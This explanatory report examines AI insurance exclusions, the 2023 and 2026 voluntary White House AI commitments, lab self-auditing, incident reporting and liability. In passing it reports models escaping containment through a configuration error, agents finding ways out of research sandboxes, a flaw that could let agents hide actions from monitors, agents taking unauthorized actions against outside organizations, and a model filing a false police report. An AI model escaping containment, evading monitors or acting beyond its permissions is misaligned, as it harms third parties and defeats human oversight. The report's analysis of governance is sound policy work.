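Many insurers would rather not cover AI. Phillips's *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (2026) reports that more than 60 US insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all of them use the wording yet. Hunton's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed across 49 states by mid-2026. That number is larger mostly because insurers file the same exclusion in many states. It averages about 48 per state, which is in line with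 Phillips's count.

Those filings concern general liability policies, which mainly pay for injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. A leak of customer records normally falls under the cyber policy. But National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* warns that insurers are also adding exclusions to many cyber policies, such as one for "model manipulation". Read broadly, that phrase could cover prompt injection, the attack a company with agents most needs to insure against. Before renewal, a security officer can also ask the insurer whether the cyber policy excludes prompt injection.

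The research organization RAND read insurers' filings and found that most neither cover nor exclude AI losses explicitly (Hinton, *RAND Read The Filings*, 2026). In September, the insurer AXA XL named four kinds of AI loss, including a data breach and an outage at a critical AI provider, and said that each involves different policies, but it did not say which ones (Hinton, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, 2026).

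Insurance policies written specifically for AI can also leave gaps. Hunton found some that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A company whose software calls a model by an alias such as "latest" could lose its cover when the alias switches to a new model. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which, read strictly, would exclude every frontier model.

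Insurance is so far a weak check on AI vendors. Insurers helped spread multi-factor login because they could refuse cover to companies without it, and the company applying was the one that had to change. With a frontier model, they question the customer, who cannot change the model, and collect documents that the lab wrote. An insurer that excludes AI losses has little reason to do even that. Insurers could become an effective check if they compared claims by lab and charged customers of the worse labs more. They see losses across many companies, which no single customer does, and a flaw in one popular model could bring thousands of claims at once. For now, a security officer can expect the insurer's questions to improve the company's own records but reveal little about the lab.

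### Matching the evidence to the risk

| Risk | Evidence that bears on it | What the customer has to check itself |
|---|---|---|
| Data handed to the model | SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 on storage and access; contract terms on training and retention | Whether staff use the company's account or their own |
| An agent that misuses its permissions | System card results on planted instructions; AIUC-1 tests; outside reviews such as METR's | The agent with its real tools, permissions and limits |
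| A vendor that fails or withdraws service | SOC 2, if it includes availability; published retirement dates; notice terms | Which products share a lab, and whether the substitute works |
| Attackers who use AI | Government tests and system cards on hacking ability | How fast the company detects intruders and repairs flaws |

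## September to December 2026: the case for and against voluntary safeguards

Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors for their models by 31 December 2026. No law sets a penalty for breaking that promise. Customers rely on promises like this for much of what they know about the safety of frontier models.

"Voluntary safeguards" can mean limits that a lab places on its own models, such as refusing to write exploits, vetting customers or halting a training run. The term can also mean controls that a company places on its own use of a model, such as a spending limit on an agent. A company can test its own controls at any time, but it cannot test a lab's limits on an unreleased model. If the company's controls fail, it usually bears much of the loss. If the lab's limits fail, the failure may hurt someone who never bought anything from the lab, as happened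 to Hugging Face in July. So a security officer can reasonably want binding rules for labs and still prefer to choose the company's own controls. Most of the public argument in the autumn concerned the labs.

### From the 2023 commitments to the White House Accord

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated audio and images. The other commitments covered public reporting, research into harm to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered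 the same issues, but nobody set up a way to check whether they did.

President Trump and company executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) The accord focuses on control of the models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 voluntary commitments, are not among the six.

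The accord has four layers of control and originally had no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Layer | Step agreed in December | Deadline | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models during training and use, including against unintended hacking | Announce a roadmap, then have minimum internal standards in place | 31 December 2026, then 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards are |
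| An internal team that checks the controls and gets faults repaired | Form the team | 31 December 2026 | Its size and its power to stop work |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one | 31 December 2026 | When the audit must finish |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports | "Aim" to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 | What happens if it doesn't meet |

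The word "aim" comes from the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord also doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditors report to the company's board committee, and published accounts of the terms don't mention any duty to give customers a copy of the report.

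Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the result as a light regulatory approach. It also notes that the task force, created on 4 October, must report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days after its creation, at the start of February.

The Federal Trade Commission may be able to enforce the promises indirectly, because it can act against companies that mislead customers. In 2020 it reached a settlement with Zoom over false claims about the encryption of its video calls. A lab might face a similar case if it advertised an auditor it had never hired, but probably not if it hired a weak auditor and said so.

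### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

Under most of the commitments, the companies promised to act but not to provide evidence that they had, so it is hard to tell whether they kept their word. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole group settled the rest.

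The average company met 53% of the indicators. Five of the six companies in the new accord had signed in 2023, and four of those five scored above the average: OpenAI (83%), Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Meta (67%). The fifth, Nvidia, scored 50%. Apple had the lowest score, 13%.

The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that must be a mistake, because the other five companies each scored two-thirds or less, so the average could not be above 21%. Only Google and Inflection got credit for giving their trust and safety teams real resources or authority, which is a bad sign for the internal teams due in December.

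These scores measure disclosure, and a company may protect its weights well without publishing how, since security staff have good reasons to keep such details private. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Companies that make no pictures or sound got full marks for labelling them, and the average falls to just under half if that commitment is excluded. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them.

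The scores also don't show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and might have done the same work without signing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the earliest signatories' ordinary business better than that of later ones. They recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the company's role and be publicly verifiable. The accord is more precise than its predecessor, because a company has either hired an auditor or not, but it does little to help the public verify compliance.

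### OpenAI stops training for eleven days

Documents can't show what a lab will do when caution conflicts with its interests. OpenAI gave some evidence in 2026, when it twice halted some of its own work without a regulator's order.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks. Under the procedure it introduced then, monitoring tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Staff must stop the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. During the Hugging Face incident, more than five hours passed between the decisive alert and the first shutdowns.

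In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September, then had teams of agents try to break out of its closed research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October without live internet access. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web's software uses, so the exercise also benefited people outside OpenAI.

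The pause took working time away from OpenAI's most valuable product, and the company used that time well. But the model got out a month after the company announced its August improvements, and OpenAI alone decided when to stop, what counted as repaired and when to start again. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

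The pause was also short, at eleven days. OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so it does not seem to have lost its place near the front by pausing. The pause shows that a lab will stop briefly after a scare, but it is much harder to know whether one would stop for six months while a competitor kept going. The best evidence on that point is that OpenAI has also delayed products. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that every model must now pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

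### Speed and technical knowledge

Voluntary rules can respond quickly to events. The accord's clause on models that hack into systems came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had done so. The EU, by contrast, adopted its AI Act in 2024 and has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, by which time the products they describe may no longer be on sale.

The accord came together quickly partly because it demands little, though. Its signatories needed two more months to agree on dates, and more than three years after the 2023 commitments, Congress had still passed no general law to replace them. Governments can also act fast, as they did with the June order that took two models offline. On balance, that episode probably helps the defenders of voluntary rules, because officials acted within hours on evidence that many security specialists thought thin, and rules made that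 quickly may well be crude.

Labs also know things that regulators don't. OpenAI learned of several of the September flaws only when its own agents found them inside its systems. A regulator writing a containment standard without that knowledge would miss some of these flaws and might forbid harmless things.

But a lab's knowledge is a better reason to let it help design the tests than to let it decide whether it has passed. Letting labs influence the design also has risks. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, the June order gives AI companies significant influence over which models the government's voluntary review covers. In August the largest labs met officials at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller labs were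 unhappy about the secrecy. Security officers have the same problem, because a private rulebook doesn't help them judge whether a supplier follows it.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A voluntary standard can become hard to refuse. NIST, the US standards agency, published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as a voluntary list of good practices. In 2017 a presidential order required federal agencies to use it. Since 2018 Ohio has given companies that follow it, or a similar standard, a defence in some lawsuits over data breaches. Large customers and insurers also base their questions to companies on it, so a company may still ignore the framework but will have to explain why.

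Similarly, TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) warns that companies with federal contracts may find that taking part in the government's review of new models is an unofficial requirement.

The framework's weakness is that most companies assess themselves against it. It has given buyers and suppliers a common vocabulary, but good evidence that it has reduced breaches is hard to find.

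Vulnerability disclosure is a better precedent. In the 1990s, a researcher who told a software company about a flaw could expect to be ignored or threatened with legal action. Over time, researchers and companies settled on a custom in which the researcher tells the company privately, waits for a fixed period, often 90 days, and then publishes. Governments later adopted this custom. In 2020 the US told its civilian agencies to accept such reports, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires makers of digital products to have a policy for handling them.

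That custom worked because researchers could publish without the company's permission, so a company that ignored a report knew the flaw would become public anyway. Outsiders cannot examine a model that a lab is still testing, so they cannot put the same pressure on the lab. The July incident became public as soon as it did because Hugging Face was the victim and was free to talk about it.

### An invented example: two labs and a purchasing rule

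Customers can pressure labs by refusing to buy. Whether that is enough depends on how much the strict customers spend and what they accept as proof.

Suppose two labs each make €100 million a year from business customers. A real safeguard, meaning thorough outside tests and the delays they cause, costs a lab €20 million. If only one lab pays for it, the other releases its models sooner and takes €30 million of business from the careful one. A lab that skips the safeguard also has accidents, which cost it €15 million a year on average and cost its competitor the same amount because customers grow wary of the whole industry.

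Some customers then refuse to buy from any lab without the safeguard. If only one lab has it, they all buy from that lab, and if neither does, they buy nothing. The table shows each lab's yearly profit in millions of euros for different amounts of profit that each lab initially makes from these customers.

| Profit from strict customers, per lab | Both labs pay for the safeguard | Only one pays: careful lab / other lab | Neither pays | Result |
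|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 each | 35 / 115 | 70 each | Neither pays |
| 10 | 80 each | 45 / 105 | 60 each | Neither pays |
| 25 | 80 each | 60 / 90 | 45 each | One pays |
| 40 | 80 each | 75 / 75 | 30 each | Both pay |

With no strict customers, a lab earns more by skipping the safeguard whether or not its competitor pays for it. It earns 115 instead of 80 if the competitor pays, and 70 instead of 35 if the competitor doesn't. Both labs therefore skip it and earn 70 each, although each would earn 80 if they could trust each other to pay. Critics of voluntary rules have this competitive pressure in mind. A small group of strict customers slightly lowers both labs' earnings but doesn't change their choice.

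At €25 million the market splits, with one lab serving the strict customers and the other serving everyone else. This may suit a bank, but it doesn't protect people harmed by the second lab's accidents. Both labs pay for safeguards only when the strict customers are worth more than €35 million to each, which is over a third of the market.

Exceptions quickly weaken the requirement. If customers worth €40 million per lab adopt it, but half waive it whenever an exciting model comes out, it applies to only €20 million and the market splits again. Companies that bypass their own AI governance to move faster, as many in EY's September survey did, would probably waive this requirement too.

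A weak requirement can do more harm than none. Suppose the strict customers accept a certificate that costs €5 million and changes nothing about how the lab works. If one lab buys the certificate and its competitor adopts the real safeguard, the first earns 110 and the second only 35. Both labs therefore buy the certificate and earn 65 each, which is less than they made before there was any requirement, and the accidents continue.

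Real labs are not quite this trapped. They face the same competitors year after year, which makes cooperation easier, and some of their staff and executives care about safety for its own sake. In August the frontier companies signed a joint letter about pacing their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Axios observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or staging releases, and neither was stopping. Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that had made OpenAI pause. That may be true, but competitive pressure would also make a lab want to believe it.

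The table doesn't count harm to people or companies that buy from neither lab. Its figures would be the same even if skipping each safeguard also did them €50 million of damage. A purchasing rule can therefore protect customers fairly well, but a company attacked by a lab's test, as Hugging Face was, needs other protection.

### Auditors whom the labs choose

The accord's audits could provide a real safeguard or only a €5 million certificate. Each company picks its own auditor and can switch the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November review show that even a willing lab may remove the evidence its reviewers found most useful.

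According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026), a Turkish account, Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to restrict what outside evaluators may do with the information they gather, only weeks after the two labs had joined a voluntary program that lets evaluators in. Some limits are reasonable, because an evaluator's notes might include trade secrets or instructions for an attack. But the limits will also determine how much of an audit reaches customers.

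Listed companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, and investors still rely on the result. But financial auditors follow common standards and sign an opinion that anyone can read. In the United States, a public board has also inspected them since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed. Before that, the American profession largely policed itself. The accord has the same payment arrangement, but so far it has no common standards, public opinions or public inspection. Its signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and they accept in the text that laws may eventually make sense, so the accord could develop in the same direction, preferably before AI has a failure comparable to Enron.

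### Models outside every promise

Voluntary commitments bind only the companies that make them. None of the accord's six signatories is Chinese, but Chinese labs publish some of the best open-weight models. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot monitor or shut down that copy.

Open-weight models also make the two labs' problem worse. If a third supplier with no safeguards took €25 million from each of the two careful labs, each would earn €55 million, less than the €70 million they earn when neither pays for safeguards. Labs can then argue that caution only moves sales to a less careful supplier.

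This objection is fairly weak as a case against voluntary rules in particular, because compulsory national rules have the same limitation. An American statute would not reach a model that a criminal has already downloaded from a Chinese lab. The objection also leaves out the value of open models to defenders, including Hugging Face, which relied on one when the commercial models refused to help. Under either kind of rule, a security officer still has to plan for attackers with a capable model that doesn't refuse.

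### Three open letters

Three groups published open letters on AI and security between August and October. They wanted different things, largely because they had different concerns.

| | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Google | 20 advocacy groups and five individuals | About 400 scientists from 34 countries |
| Main worry | Attackers who use AI | Labs that set their own safety rules | Models that escape from tests |
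| Main request | Tools, money and wider access to strong models for defenders | Binding government standards and compulsory independent audits | An international body for containment standards and incident reports |
| New legal duties for labs | None | Yes | Eventually, through formal oversight |

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the open letter published in August, urges every organization to treat cyber defence as urgently as a live incident (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter*, Engadget). Some of the advice is specific and good, such as using cheaper models for broad scanning and saving frontier models for the hardest problems. The signatories want governments to fund hospitals, water utilities and local authorities that cannot pay for their own defence.

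The letter asks labs to provide access, funding and threat assessments, and to make agents' identities traceable. It does not ask them to report break-ins by their own models or accept liability for them, although OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack only five weeks earlier. Its defenders could fairly answer that it is about attackers, and that rules for labs would not patch a hospital's old servers. Still, a company that signed it has supported only the safeguards that create customers for AI security tools.

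The September letter went to the leaders of the US Senate on the 16th, two weeks before the accord. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published the text (ARI, 2026). The signatories, who include Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cite the summer's incidents and accounts from whistleblowers. They want the government to set enforceable standards and Congress to leave room for stricter state laws. They write that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", an objection that also applies to the accord.

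The best reply to them is that the letter doesn't say what the standards should require or who in government has the skill to write them, and that a bad standard could make bad practice harder to change. These problems are a good reason to start with duties that need little technical detail, such as reporting and outside audits, but they don't justify having no duties at all.

The scientists published their letter on 13 October, with AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that they want labs to isolate cyber-capable models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They consider voluntary commitments insufficient. They also concede that some of the incidents came from "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that better closed environments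 could have prevented.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The two sides mostly agree on the facts. If ordinary engineering would have prevented the break-ins, a new international body looks excessive. But engineers already know most of what a containment standard would require, so someone could write one soon. OpenAI's decision to train without live internet access suggests that the scientists' central demand is feasible, at least for training and for one rich lab.

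The international body is the weakest part of the plan, because it would need the cooperation of both the US and China. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a similar "technology stability board", according to BetaKit. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act is already enough to deal with rogue AI systems, though the Commission does not apply it to models in testing unless they get out.

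### What security people want made compulsory

Security specialists disagree on much, but they repeatedly ask that labs report incidents, be liable for the damage their products cause, and submit to independent testing.

**Incident reporting** has the most support and would probably cost the least. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the October letter, told BetaKit that the drafters had talked with people in the AI and security communities. The drafters want labs to report every containment failure, and they want the reports to be published eventually. Since July, OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity and informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents. Most of these cases would have stayed unknown without this voluntary search. Tamindir also mentions a test in which an Anthropic model sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia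 police. Anthropic noticed two months later and then told the police.

That last case shows the limit of a reporting deadline, since a lab cannot report what it hasn't noticed. A 72-hour rule would have changed little in July either, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it worked out that its models were responsible. A duty to keep logs and investigate alerts would have mattered more. Reporting could also make the labs that search hardest look the worst, because they would report the most. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Airlines must report accidents, but pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a program that NASA has run since 1976, and prompt reporting protects them from some penalties. NASA doesn't punish anyone, and the aviation regulator can't easily use the reports against the pilots.

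**Product liability** is an older demand. Bruce Schneier has argued for some twenty years that software makers will spend too little on security until they have to pay for the harm their flaws cause. The Biden administration proposed such a law in 2023, but Congress did not pass it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost private data, so if an AI agent deletes a company's business records, the company still has to rely on its contract.

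Liability would protect third parties, whom no purchasing rule protects. Courts could often separate a lab's fault from a customer's, though the usual objection is that they would struggle to because the customer decides what an agent can access. A lab controls its own test environment, and a customer the permissions it grants. Other cases would be harder, such as when an agent follows an instruction planted in an email. A law could also follow Ohio's example and give a defence to labs that meet a recognized standard, which would give the voluntary standards some legal weight.

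**Independent testing** is limited by a shortage of testers. METR's longer review of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and six companies now need an auditor at once. Government institutes can help, but politics can interrupt their work. Until October, the Trump administration blocked American labs from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models. A lab that pays its tester directly also has power over it. The ECB, by contrast, charges the banks it supervises a fee, and a bank that dislikes its supervisor cannot hire another. A levy on labs could fund testing in the same way, but collecting it would require a law.

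### What to ask a lab in January

Until such laws exist, a customer can make some voluntary promises binding by putting them in its contract. A useful clause might read: "The supplier will send the customer a summary of its external auditor's findings within 30 days of receiving them, and will say which model versions the audit covered." If the lab fails to send the summary, the customer has a legal claim, which it would not have under the accord alone. Large buyers may get such a clause when they renew their contracts. A small company has a better chance if its trade association asks on behalf of all its members.

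Any customer can put these questions to the six companies after the December deadline:

- Who is the auditor, and what else does that firm sell you?
- Does the audit cover models in training and internal use, or only the product we buy?
- When will the auditor finish, and what will customers see?
- Can the auditor publish a finding that you disagree with?

A security officer can learn something from the choice of auditor, because one that has tested models before is more likely to find real faults than one whose experience is in checking passwords and office procedures. Still, it makes sense to give the appointment no weight in the risk register until there are results. If a lab misses a deadline, its customers should ask why. A late audit by a strong reviewer would be more useful than an on-time one by a weak firm, but if the lab won't explain the delay, customers have good reason to test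 their substitute model again.
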